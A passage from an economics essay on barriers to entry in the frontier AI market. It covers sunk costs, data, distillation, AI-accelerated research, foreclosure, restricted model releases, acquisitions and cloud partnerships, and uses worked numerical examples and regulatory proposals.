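Amazon, Microsoft and Google received 61 per cent of cloud infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026. The OECD puts the share of the three largest providers at 74 per cent in 2023, but the two estimates may define the market differently, so the lower figure is poor evidence that concentration has fallen. A shortage of computing power can also stop a developer from growing after it has reached the frontier, as when Moonshot had to turn away subscribers to Kimi K3.

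### Why a larger market may not hold more developers

As training costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. Korinek and Vipra noted that demand was growing too, and thought it unclear whether costs or expected profits would grow faster. The economist John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) gives a reason to expect that growing demand will make less room for new developers. In some industries, technology largely fixes the cost of entry, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory. In others, firms choose how much to spend on advertising or research, and buyers reward the firms that spend more. Sutton called this second kind of cost endogenous because competition between the firms determines how large it is.

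Suppose customers pay AI developers $30 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer must spend a fixed $10 billion a year to compete. If they share the market equally, three developers can break even. If that surplus doubles to $60 billion, six can.

Now suppose developers can buy quality with extra spending, and that a developer's share of the market is

*F*<sub>i</sub><sup>1.5</sup> / Σ*F*<sub>j</sub><sup>1.5</sup>,

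where *F*<sub>i</sub> is its own spending and the sum covers every developer, including itself. Doubling its spending makes a developer about 2.8 times as attractive to customers. If each developer chooses the most profitable amount given what the others spend, three of them will each spend a third of the available money and break even, whatever the size of the market.

| Money left after running costs | If entry costs a fixed $10 billion | If spending buys quality |
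|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 3 developers, each spending $10 billion | 3 developers, each spending $10 billion |
| $60 billion | 6 developers, each spending $10 billion | 3 developers, each spending $20 billion |

In the larger market, a developer that kept its spending at $10 billion while two rivals spent $20 billion each would win 15 per cent of the sales, or $9 billion, and lose money. A fourth developer that matched the others' $20 billion would take in only $15 billion.

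Sutton showed more generally that concentration in such industries cannot fall below a certain level, however large the market becomes. That level depends on how strongly buyers reward quality. With an exponent of 1.2 instead of 1.5, six developers could break even. In *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), Sutton added that an industry can stay fragmented if customers need different kinds of product and if research on one kind does little to improve the others.

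Frontier AI fits Sutton's theory fairly well. Scaling laws relate a model's performance to the computation put into it, so developers have some idea of what extra money will buy. Business customers have mostly paid for the best models. Menlo's figures also show business spending on AI growing 5.4-fold in a year while API sales became more concentrated. Sutton's theory explains this more easily than a fixed cost of entry does, though one year of data could have other explanations.

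In Sutton's theory, high sunk costs limit how many developers can survive, but the survivors can change. Even in a market with room for only three, all three can still be under pressure to keep improving if a well-funded newcomer could replace any that stopped. High sunk costs are therefore a good reason to expect few frontier developers, but a weaker reason to think the current ones are safe from replacement.

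### Catching up with last year's frontier

The cost of reaching the frontier is rising, while the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability is falling. In his talk, Korinek put improvements in training methods at 2.5-fold a year. The growth rates for computation and spending imply that a dollar also buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. Together, these gains cut the cost of training a model of a given ability by a factor of roughly 3.3 each year.

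On those figures, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $300 million to train in one year and $90 million in two. Over the same period, the cost of a frontier training run would rise to $3.1 billion and then $9.5 billion. People can therefore agree on the figures and still disagree about whether AI is becoming cheap or impossibly expensive to enter, depending on whether they mean matching today's models or competing at the frontier.

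DeepSeek's low reported costs for R1 are mainly evidence that it is getting cheaper to match what leading developers have already done. Open-weight models reduce the cost further. A newcomer can download one, skip the most expensive stage of training and spend its money on improving the model for particular customers. But the newcomer then depends on another developer continuing to publish good models.

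Being able to match last year's frontier models cheaply does not by itself make entry profitable, because the prices of older abilities fall so quickly. A company that had matched them could still be a serious threat if it built on that work to reach the current frontier, but it would then have to pay the cost of developing a frontier model.

### Data that newcomers lack

Some owners of training data will not sell it to a newcomer at any price. Even public text has become harder to collect. Korinek and Vipra cite a 2024 study in which 79 per cent of American news sites blocked the programs that OpenAI uses to copy web pages. Developers that collected these pages before the sites blocked them may have an advantage over a company starting now. This would be a barrier even under Stigler's narrow definition, because only newcomers bear the cost. Courts could reduce the advantage by making earlier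 developers pay for what they copied, and the *New York Times* has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles.

Some developers also train on data from popular services they own. Google uses material from YouTube, Meta uses material from Facebook and Instagram, and xAI uses posts from X. Exclusive licences can create a similar advantage. If a medical publisher licensed its archive to several developers, newcomers would face an extra cost, but an exclusive licence would leave every other developer without the archive. The OECD lists such exclusive partnerships among the main risks to competition in data.

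User feedback is the best-known way a lead in data can sustain itself. People use the best model, their conversations help the developer improve it, and the improvement attracts more people. Korinek and Vipra think this loop matters for AI models but is not the main reason the models improve. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who shows that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if the value of extra data falls quickly enough.

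Suppose a model's quality rises by one point each time its developer doubles its stock of useful conversations. A leader with 1 billion conversations is 3.3 points ahead of a rival with 100 million. If each collects another 100 million, the rival gains one point and the leader gains 0.14. If the leader collects ten times as many as the rival, because it has ten times the users, both stocks double and the gap stays at 3.3 points. In this example, user feedback can preserve a lead, but the lead widens only if the leader's stock grows by a larger percentage than the rival's.

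Businesses hold much of the other valuable data themselves, such as a hospital's treatment records or a manufacturer's years of machine readings. This data helps adapt a model to the business that owns it, and the business can choose which developer to work with. The data protects an established developer from rivals only if that developer can train its general models on it or if moving it to another developer's system is expensive.

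Developers can also replace scarce data with computation, by training on model-generated text or simulation results. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that about 70 per cent of the training data for GPT-5 would be synthetic. Synthetic data makes a shortage of data less of an obstacle, but a newcomer then needs more of the computing power that only a few companies can afford.

### Copying a leader's answers

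Distillation weakens the leaders' remaining advantage in data. A follower that trains on the output of a leader's model gets some of the benefit of the leader's private data and user feedback without having access to either.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's answers. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges. If the average answer was 1,000 tokens long, the answers would have cost about $400,000 at $25 per million tokens, the price of Claude Opus 4.8 later that year. That is far less than the cost of training a frontier model, though the three developers would also have had to build and train models good enough to learn from the answers.

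The number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much the three companies' models improved, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. According to Taboga, it is unresolved how well distillation works and how much it costs, and therefore how long proprietary data will protect the leaders.

Long tasks are harder to copy than short answers. The solution to a mathematics problem contains most of what a copy has to learn, but an agent that repairs a large program may make hundreds of choices, each depending on what happened after the last. Suppose a copy makes the same choice as the original 99 per cent of the time, and any other choice ruins the task. It will complete a 10-step task about 90 per cent as often as the original, but a 200-step task only about 13 per cent as often. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, but a copy trained only on the leader's successful runs has few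 examples of how to recover from its own.

A leader can make distillation harder by showing customers only the final result and hiding the model's reasoning. DeepSeek R1 was unusual for its time in revealing its reasoning. A follower can respond with reinforcement learning, in which its model attempts long tasks and is rewarded for success, but this takes a great deal of computing power and a supply of tasks whose results a computer can check. So if customers come to value long tasks most, distillation will become a less effective way to avoid the cost of entry.

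### When AI does the research

Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop" that could protect a leader better than chips or data do. A developer with better internal models than its rivals can use them to do research faster, which gives it a better next model and a larger advantage in later research. They thought this could let a leader pull further and further ahead, as long as progress did not get harder too quickly.

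A simplified model makes the condition clearer. Let *A* be the ability of a developer's best internal model, and suppose it improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>φ</sup>,

where *k* depends on the developer's staff and computing power. The exponent φ measures how much a better model speeds up further improvement, after allowing for the remaining problems getting harder. The table shows a leader that starts at 2 and a follower that starts at 1, with the same *k* of 0.25 a year.

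| φ | Leader after one year | Follower after one year | Leader's ability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2.57 | 1.28 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 1.33 | 3.0 |

When φ is above 1, returns are increasing and the leader's relative advantage grows, so the follower's product would become steadily less competitive. With φ at 2, the equation would give the leader infinite ability after two years, so it cannot hold for long, but something like it could hold long enough to decide which developer wins the market.

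However, the delay between the two developers does not grow. With φ at 2, the follower takes two years to reach the leader's starting ability and would reach any later level two years after the leader did. The delay would grow only if the leader had some further advantage, such as using its extra revenue to buy more chips, and would shrink only if the follower learned from the leader or spent more on research.

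AI may also speed up only part of research. Suppose it makes tasks that take up 60 per cent of research time ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. Research as a whole then takes 46 per cent as long, so it is only about 2.2 times as fast. Waiting for experiments to finish on a limited supply of chips could easily be one of the parts that AI does not speed up.

### OpenAI's pretraining losses

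Some of the best new evidence on self-improvement comes from the leading developers' own measurements. The loss from pretraining, the first stage of training, measures how poorly a model predicts text outside its training data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's losses on 22 November and proposed using them as a common measure of progress.

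OpenAI reported the losses of 13 models on part of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), by researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. At the new rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

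If AI research assistants caused the change, a developer without them would soon be far behind. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, argues for a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. If so, two years of ordinary human research took effect at once, on chips that OpenAI had accumulated in the meantime. OpenAI's data offer some support for this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Such slow progress makes the later acceleration look larger, and such a recovery would give OpenAI no lasting advantage over rivals that had never stalled.

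Loss also doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. The change in 2026 is much clearer in the losses than in broader measures of capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices show no matching break in trend. METR's researchers hypothesize that this gap may arise because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens.

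METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain, but it had no decisive evidence.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers another reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (comments begun in 2024). OpenAI's progress became roughly twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up similarly about a year later, which allowed it to catch up. The later acceleration may therefore be a second company making the same advance, in which case it is evidence of a shrinking lead. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this account. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed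 it to reasoning models.

Measurements of real work give a further reason for caution. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts of the length of task that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

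None of this rules out a stronger effect soon. In another METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. OpenAI has said that AI could bring a surge of advances in pretraining as early as 2027. On the evidence so far, AI is helping the leaders with their research, but no one has shown that it helps them so much more than their rivals that a lead now sustains itself.

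### How a lead leaks away

A leading developer's advantage in research depends on what it keeps to itself, because rivals can often use the models it sells to write code and plan experiments. If a developer's internal model makes its researchers three times as productive, and the version it sells makes its rivals' researchers 2.5 times as productive, its advantage from the model is only 20 per cent. That advantage would grow if the developer delayed its releases or gave its best models only to chosen customers. The OECD warns that such selective access could favour large incumbents.

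Ideas also spread when researchers change jobs. Korinek and Vipra count hiring as a cost of entry, because newcomers have to pay a premium to attract people from the leaders. But those people bring their knowledge with them, which speeds up entry. Published research used to spread ideas more cheaply. Since ChatGPT appeared, the leading developers have become more secretive about how they design their models, which slows down anyone trying to follow.

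Safety commitments could also shorten a lead. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and pass each one only when they are better able to understand and monitor their models. In response, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's losses and welcomed shared measures, but pointed out drawbacks of relying on loss. Leaders that stopped at such a limit would lose some of their advantage even if every developer stopped there too, because followers could keep improving until they reached it.

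### Whether decades are still the right horizon

Schumpeter considered competition over decades, but AI models become obsolete within months, so a defender of his argument could reasonably count generations of models instead of years. Ten generations might take only a few years, and in that time rivals could have as many chances to overtake the leader as a challenger in the car industry had in several decades.

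Such a count means little unless each generation gives rivals a new chance. If the leader has a 20 per cent chance of losing its place in each generation, it has only about an 11 per cent chance of keeping it through ten. Now suppose the leader's models improve its research, so that each generation it survives halves its chance of losing its place in the next. Its chance of surviving all ten rises to about 65 per cent, and further generations would hardly lower that figure.

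So Schumpeter's advice to be patient is sound only while rivals' chances of success stay roughly constant. If those chances are shrinking, a regulator that waits decades for evidence will learn whether entry worked only when it is too late for rivals to succeed. Self-improving AI could also give a permanent leader political power, a danger that Schumpeter's measure of economic performance leaves out.

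A regulator can track whether those chances are shrinking without knowing exactly how AI research works. The most useful measure would be how long followers take to match each new leading model, preferably on long tasks. If that delay kept growing even though followers had enough money and chips, self-improvement would be a likely reason. A widening gap in test scores would be weaker evidence because, as the earlier example showed, the gap can widen while the delay stays the same.

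### Four futures for the market

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four scenarios, which depend on how interchangeable AI models will become and how much capital it will take to build a competitive one. The table adds the findings from this section that would point towards each scenario.

| Scenario | Interchangeable models? | Capital needed | Findings that would point to it | What entry would be like |
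|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | The cost of reaching the frontier falls, and distillation works even for long tasks | Easy, with little profit for anyone |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Training costs keep rising, but several developers' best models stay close together | Hard, though customers can switch between existing developers |
| Specialized Frontiers | Not in specialised fields | Low | Private records improve a model more than extra computation does | Easy for a company with good data in its field, hard for one without |
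| Big AI | No | High | Extra spending keeps buying better models, and followers take longer to catch up | Hard, with lasting profits for the leaders |

Gahntz names the second scenario after crude oil, which is much the same whoever sells it but which only very large companies can afford to extract. The evidence from 2026 does not rule out either this scenario or Big AI. Training costs are high in both scenarios. The top closed models have similar test scores, and the price of each new ability falls quickly, as one would expect if models were becoming interchangeable. But business spending has concentrated on the most capable models, and the gap between them and the best open-weight models appears to have widened. The market may also split between interchangeable models for everyday work and a few expensive ones for the hardest tasks.

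Big AI is also the only scenario that would justify the high valuations of the frontier developers. People who invest at those valuations are in effect betting that entry will stay difficult, and a regulator who relies on easy entry is betting against them. The investors may be wrong, and their money also funds challengers.

Self-improvement could produce a more extreme version of Big AI, with one lasting leader instead of several. Schumpeter's argument would be weakest in this case, because even a well-funded newcomer could not buy the years of automated research it had missed.

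Gahntz expects the companies that supply chips and computing power to do well in all four scenarios. Even cheap, interchangeable models need hardware to run on. Newcomers would therefore still depend on a few suppliers, some of which, including Google, also sell their own AI models.

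## Whether the leaders can block or buy their rivals

High training costs may keep newcomers out even if nobody intends that, but a leader can also block or buy a rival that can afford them. If doing so is cheaper than improving its own products, the threat of entry won't force the leader to compete.

Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, cite a study which found that half of the companies that join American stock markets disappear within about ten and a half years. But Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have each dominated several markets for years. Stucke and Ezrachi attribute this partly to network effects and control of data, and partly to conduct they call "acquire-copy-or-kill". A company can also last by serving its customers well, so regulators need a way to tell why a particular company has stayed dominant.

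One useful test is whether a practice would still be profitable if it had no effect on rivals' chances of entering. Janusz Ordover and Robert Willig proposed a similar definition of predatory behaviour in 1981, and Segal and Whinston, in *Antitrust in Innovative Industries* (2007), extend the idea to practices that discourage newcomers' research. Suppose a developer pays a phone maker $1 billion a year to make its assistant the default. The payment passes the test if the extra users bring in $1.3 billion. It fails if they bring in $700 million and the payment is profitable only because a challenger gives up. The test can miss some harm, because a practice may be profitable even without its effect on entry and still keep rivals out.

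### What a newcomer needs besides a model

Complementary assets are the things besides the model that a firm needs to sell it, such as data centres, distribution and customers' trust. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), predict that control of these assets will keep AI concentrated even though patents and secrecy are unlikely to stop newcomers for long. They draw on David Teece's 1986 theory that when competitors can easily copy an innovation, much of the profit goes to whoever owns the complementary assets.

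Suppose five companies can build equally good medical assistants, but only one has contracts with hospitals and a secure system for handling patients' records. Competition drives down the price of the models, but the company with the contracts can still charge for access to the hospitals, even if its model was the last to appear.

Azoulay and his co-authors list six assets: computing power, the ability to run models for many users, safety and governance procedures, benchmarks, large amounts of non-public training data, and the data that users generate. They expect the owners of these assets to confine most newcomers to building applications on the leading models, much as phone companies do with app developers.

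Azoulay and colleagues cite the historical evidence that competitors understood the technology behind Google's search engine, Meta's social network and Amazon's shop, yet those companies kept their customers. They credit good execution, continued innovation and network effects. Competition is supposed to encourage the first two, so these cases are better evidence for the prediction that there will be few firms than for the idea that those firms blocked rivals.

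The record since 2024 is mixed. Anthropic, founded in 2021, overtook Google in sales of model access to businesses, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the prediction. But it did so with money and computing power from Amazon and Google. These owners of complementary assets influenced the terms of its entry but did not prevent it.

Control of an asset becomes a barrier to entry when a newcomer can't build or rent a substitute and the owner won't supply one on reasonable terms. A regulator could look for an owner that sells to customers in unrelated industries but refuses, delays or overcharges its competitors. The owner may reply that it has no spare capacity, or that it would never have built the asset if it had expected to share it. Records of who received capacity during a shortage would help check the first claim. The second claim is Schumpeter's case for temporary protection,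 so it is weaker for assets whose cost the owner recovered long ago.

### Switching costs, defaults and bundles

A switching cost is whatever a customer loses by changing supplier, including time, data and familiarity. If switching costs a customer the equivalent of $60 and she expects to use a rival's service for a year, that service has to be worth $5 a month more to her than her current one just to offset the loss.

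Switching between chatbots is easy, since card payments show that most subscribers leave a provider within a year. Switching may be harder with AI agents, which need permission to use a person's accounts and become more useful as they learn that person's habits. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have released personal agents for consumers since the middle of 2026. He counts 29 products that Google can connect to its assistant, including Gmail, Maps and Android, and 18 that Microsoft can connect to its own.

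A company with this many products can make its agent the default, or bundle it with something people already pay for. Colville fears that people will become locked into a few agents, whose owners could then charge merchants high commissions and favour advertisers. His count shows that Google and Microsoft have the means to do this, but not that customers want a different agent and cannot get it.

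Microsoft's experience suggests that defaults are weaker than he fears, at least for AI assistants. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) reports that Microsoft had about 70 per cent of the market for desktop operating systems and 450 million paid business seats for its office software. Only 15 million of those seats, or 3.3 per cent, also had a paid subscription to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Copilot's share of people who pay for AI fell from 18.8 per cent in July 2025 to 11.5 per cent in January 2026. In March 2026, Microsoft expanded the use of Anthropic's Claude inside Copilot. ChatGPT reached 900 million weekly users without an operating system of its own.

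Rival agents could still be easier to block than rival chatbots. A chatbot on a website can answer most questions without Microsoft's help, but an agent that manages someone's work needs access to email, calendars and files. Regulators could therefore test whether a rival's agent, with the user's permission, gets the same access as the software owner's agent, and whether users can take an agent's memory with them when they switch to another.

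The efficiency defence is serious here. An assistant is more useful when it works closely with a calendar, and each outside agent with access to email gives attackers another way in. An owner that relies on the security argument should be able to state the standard a rival must meet, and should then admit any rival that meets it.

### Worsening the service a rival buys

Foreclosure means cutting rivals off from inputs or customers they need. A developer that sells access to its model may compete with the companies that buy it. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Code and also supplies models to other coding tools, such as Cursor. A supplier in this position could answer a competitor's requests more slowly, or give it less access to new features, without changing the price. In *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) see this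 control over applications as a central issue for AI because they expect applications to matter more than ever-bigger models.

A supplier that degrades its service to a rival risks losing that rival as a customer. Suppose a supplier earns $1 million a month by selling access to an application that competes with its own product. Slower responses would move some of the application's users to the supplier's product, a gain worth $400,000 a month. Degrading the service is profitable if there is a 20 per cent chance that the competitor will leave in response, since the expected loss is $200,000, but not if the chance is 50 per cent, since the expected loss is then $500,000.

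Besanson puts this trade-off into a formal model with one supplier, which also runs an application, and many competing applications that depend on it. The difference between the quality of service it gives itself and the quality it gives its competitors is

(1/γ) { α*ms*<sub>U</sub> [(1 − *s*<sub>U</sub>) + *s*] − *p*ρη/*q* }.

The first term inside the curly brackets is the gain from attracting users. It depends on how much of an application's quality comes from the model (α), the supplier's profit per user (*m*), its application's share of users (*s*<sub>U</sub>), and the share of each competitor (*s*). The second term is the loss of revenue from selling access. It depends on the price of access (*p*), the probability that a competitor is active (ρ), how strongly that probability responds to the quality of service (η), and the quality competitors receive (*q*). The parameter γ measures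 how quickly the cost of better service rises.

The table gives results for a supplier whose application has 40 per cent of users and whose competitors each have 5 per cent. The parameter values are α = 0.8, *m* = 1.67, ρ = 0.5 and γ = 1.

| Price of access | Response of competitors to quality (η) | Quality for own application | Quality for competitors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
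| 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.33 | No discrimination |

Competitors get better service when the supplier earns more from selling to them and when they can easily leave. A regulator that forced down the price of access could make discrimination worse, because the supplier would lose less when a competitor left.

The economic model's assumption of a single supplier matters a great deal, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell strong AI models and routing software makes switching between them easier. Besanson defends the assumption by arguing that a product built around one AI model's features may depend on it even when others are available. That is plausible for some coding tools, but it means the economic model describes particular commercial relationships, not the whole market. It accounts for customers leaving for other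 suppliers only through η, and it can't show whether several suppliers would compete on service or all degrade it together. If an open-weight AI model has many hosts, a company that receives poor service from one can move to another.

The paper also ranks companies by their incentive to discriminate, with Google first and OpenAI second. The ranking is less reliable than the theory. Besanson gives Google a difference of 0.27, but putting the paper's own values for Google into its formula gives at most about 0.08, even if Google loses nothing when competitors leave. The ranking also relies heavily on switching costs and the number of a company's other products, which are not in the formula.

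Regulators need to measure whether a company favours its own application over those of customers who buy access to its models. Besanson proposes sending identical requests through the company's application and through the access it sells, at the same time of day, and comparing speed, errors and available features over several months. Nobody had published systematic measurements of this kind by April 2026, and there was no public evidence that Anthropic favoured Claude Code. Developers had complained that Claude Opus 4.6 was getting worse, but Anthropic denied deliberately moving computing power elsewhere, and a capacity shortage could have had the same effect.

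The timing of any difference in service would also be informative. In an extension of the model, the supplier treats all customers equally until they have built their products around its technology, then worsens the service to just short of the point where leaving would be worthwhile. An audit soon after a product's launch could therefore find nothing wrong. A supplier can have good reasons for treating customers differently, such as preventing abuse or honouring contracts with large customers, but it should be able to show that it treats a competitor the same as any other customer with the same volume and contract.

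### Keeping the strongest model for a few customers

A developer can also give competitors excellent service on an ordinary model while keeping a better one for itself and chosen partners. In April 2026 Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers. It sold Claude Opus 4.7 to any customer, but limited Claude Mythos Preview, which was much stronger at cybersecurity, to about a dozen partners in a programme called Project Glasswing.

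In Besanson's model, the commercial gain from such a restriction grows with the gap between the two AI models and with the share of customers excluded. The gain lasts as long as the developer withholds the stronger model and remains the only supplier. A second developer with a comparable model could end the gain at any time by selling that model to everyone.

The efficiency defence is that general release would be dangerous. If a model can find security flaws in widely used software, giving it to defenders first may protect people who are not Anthropic's customers. Besanson suggests accepting this defence if the developer publishes its reasons, gives access to everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and sets out technical conditions for wider release. He judged that Glasswing met these requirements, partly because the partners included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic.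 There would be evidence of foreclosure if a developer excluded competitors with the same need, or kept a model restricted after meeting its own safety conditions.

### Using openness against a rival

Openness usually helps entrants, but a leader can take future rivals into account when deciding how much to publish. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, last revised November 2026) analyses a developer that supplies a model to a company building an application. A new developer later offers an alternative. Greater openness makes the first model easier to adapt, but some of what its developer publishes also makes the alternative easier to adopt.

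Meanwhile, the company gains experience that is useful only with the first model. It will stay with that model if *kQ* is at least η, where *k* is the strength of this learning, *Q* is how much work the company put into adapting the model in the first period, and η is now the model's openness. The table applies the formulas to the fees and costs in one of the paper's examples.

| Strength of learning (*k*) | Best strategy | First-period fee | Openness, out of 1.5 | Does the company stay? | Developer's total revenue |
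|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | No | 7.8 |
| 0.21 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.36 | Yes | 8.1 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | Yes | 9.0 |

When learning is weak, the developer publishes everything, charges a high fee and accepts that it will lose the customer. When learning is somewhat stronger, it restricts openness to make leaving harder. When learning is stronger still, it becomes much more open and cuts its fee, because heavy use builds enough experience to keep the customer. So a cheap and fairly open model may be part of a strategy to lock customers in.

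Requiring full openness can then backfire. In the last row of the table, the developer could no longer keep the company as a customer, so it would raise its fee from 0.5 to 2.5. The company's first-period work on the model would fall from 5.1 to 3.1, but its second-period work would rise from 12.9 with the leader's model to 14.1 with the entrant's. Whether the rule does harm overall depends on which effect matters more. The problem can disappear if the company can apply its experience with one model to another, which is a reason to care about common tools and data formats.

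The basic version of this model assumes that the entrant always arrives, so it explains how a leader keeps a customer but not how it deters entry. Keeping customers could still deter entry, because an entrant who expects to win few of them has less reason to pay for a training run. In an appendix, the entrant decides whether to enter, and Xu and colleagues note that this can change the leader's choice of strategy.

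A large company may also release free models to hurt other large companies. Azoulay and his co-authors thought this was the best hope for open AI and had Meta in mind, though they called a maverick's benevolence a "thin reed". Their caution proved justified in April 2026, when Meta introduced Muse Spark without releasing its weights. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) describes a similar pattern on the internet, where large technology companies benefited from open standards and then built closed systems on top of them.

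Regulators should be slow to assume that a free model is meant to harm rivals. Customers benefit immediately, and the developer may earn money by hosting the model or attracting programmers to its other products. Stronger evidence of that intent would be internal documents showing that the release made commercial sense only if it deprived a particular challenger of revenue.

### Buying a rival or hiring its staff

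A leader can often offer a challenger more than the challenger's business would earn on its own. In the earlier patent-race example, losing to a rival cost the incumbent 120 a year, while the rival would have earned 60. A buyout at any price worth between 60 and 120 a year would make both better off, but customers would lose the competition between them.

The best-known evidence comes from the drug industry. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma followed drug projects after larger companies bought their developers. The buyers were less likely to continue a project when it overlapped with a drug they already sold, especially when they faced little competition. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma estimated that 5.3 to 7.4 per cent of the acquisitions in their sample were made to stop a future competitor. Such deals were unusually common just below the size at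 which companies had to notify the authorities.

These figures do not transfer directly to AI. Drug projects pass through public stages of testing, so researchers can see when one stops. A company that buys an AI start-up can use its ideas and staff in its next model without outsiders being able to trace them, and the purchase may speed up their use even though it removes a competitor. Still, the drug evidence suggests that most acquisitions have purposes other than stopping a competing project, and that regulators should look most closely at buyers whose products overlap with the target's.

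The main efficiency defence of letting leading developers buy rivals is that founders and investors take risks partly because they hope to sell. Segal and Whinston support this in a simple case. When an incumbent and a newcomer make a voluntary deal, both expect to gain, so the prospect of such deals encourages innovation. But the result may not hold with more than two firms. It also applies to price-fixing, which raises the reward for innovation in the same way at customers' expense, so encouraging innovation is not enough to justify a purchase.

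A leader may be able to get a rival's technology and staff without buying the company. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license technology from the chip start-up Groq and hired its top executives. According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the US Justice Department has been examining whether Nvidia chose this arrangement to avoid a merger review. The threat of entry depends less on the deal's legal form than on whether Groq can still develop chips that compete with Nvidia's.

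### The cloud companies' stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic

A company can use a partnership to gain influence over a rival without removing it from the market. In January 2025, FTC staff published a study of the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The investors had received rights to a share of revenue or profits, and some rights to consultation, control or exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for the developers to change suppliers, reduce other companies' access to computing power and skilled staff, and give the investors sensitive information about AI development. The staff did not find that the partnerships had broken the law.

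Requiring the developer to spend the money on the investor's cloud can serve an innocent purpose by lowering the net cost of the investment. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion and gets $3 billion back as payment for computing that costs it $1.8 billion to provide. Its net cost is $2.8 billion, so it may be willing to invest when an ordinary fund would not. If the cloud company has spare capacity, this is a cheap way to finance an entrant. But the arrangement becomes a barrier if the contract stops the developer from buying computing elsewhere as it grows.

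The UK's Competition and Markets Authority looked at the same partnerships and opened no full merger investigation. In September 2024 it decided that Amazon's deal with Anthropic fell outside its powers because Anthropic's UK business was too small. In November it decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft did have material influence over OpenAI, but had not moved from influence to control. These decisions were about whether a merger had taken place, so they did not settle whether the partnerships harmed competition.

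Critics think the cloud companies' position is stronger than this suggests. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues, as Gahntz does, that they are well placed to profit whichever developer succeeds. The Financial Times' *AI poses a new antitrust problem*, an opinion piece by a former FTC official, says they are taking "controlling stakes" in AI companies. The British finding on Microsoft contradicts that in the legal sense of control, but a supplier can have a great deal of influence without control.

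The partnerships have become less exclusive since then. Amazon now backs both developers, and Microsoft has agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. That makes each developer less dependent on one backer, but it gives the same investors stakes in competing developers. The most worrying signs would be an investor passing one developer's plans to another, or vetoing a product that competed with its own.

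### Nvidia and Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy the model-sharing site Hugging Face. 方 (2026) reports in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* that the $12.93 billion price includes $11.9 billion for shareholders and up to $1 billion in shares to keep employees. More than 18 million developers and 200,000 companies use the site, which holds over 3 million models.

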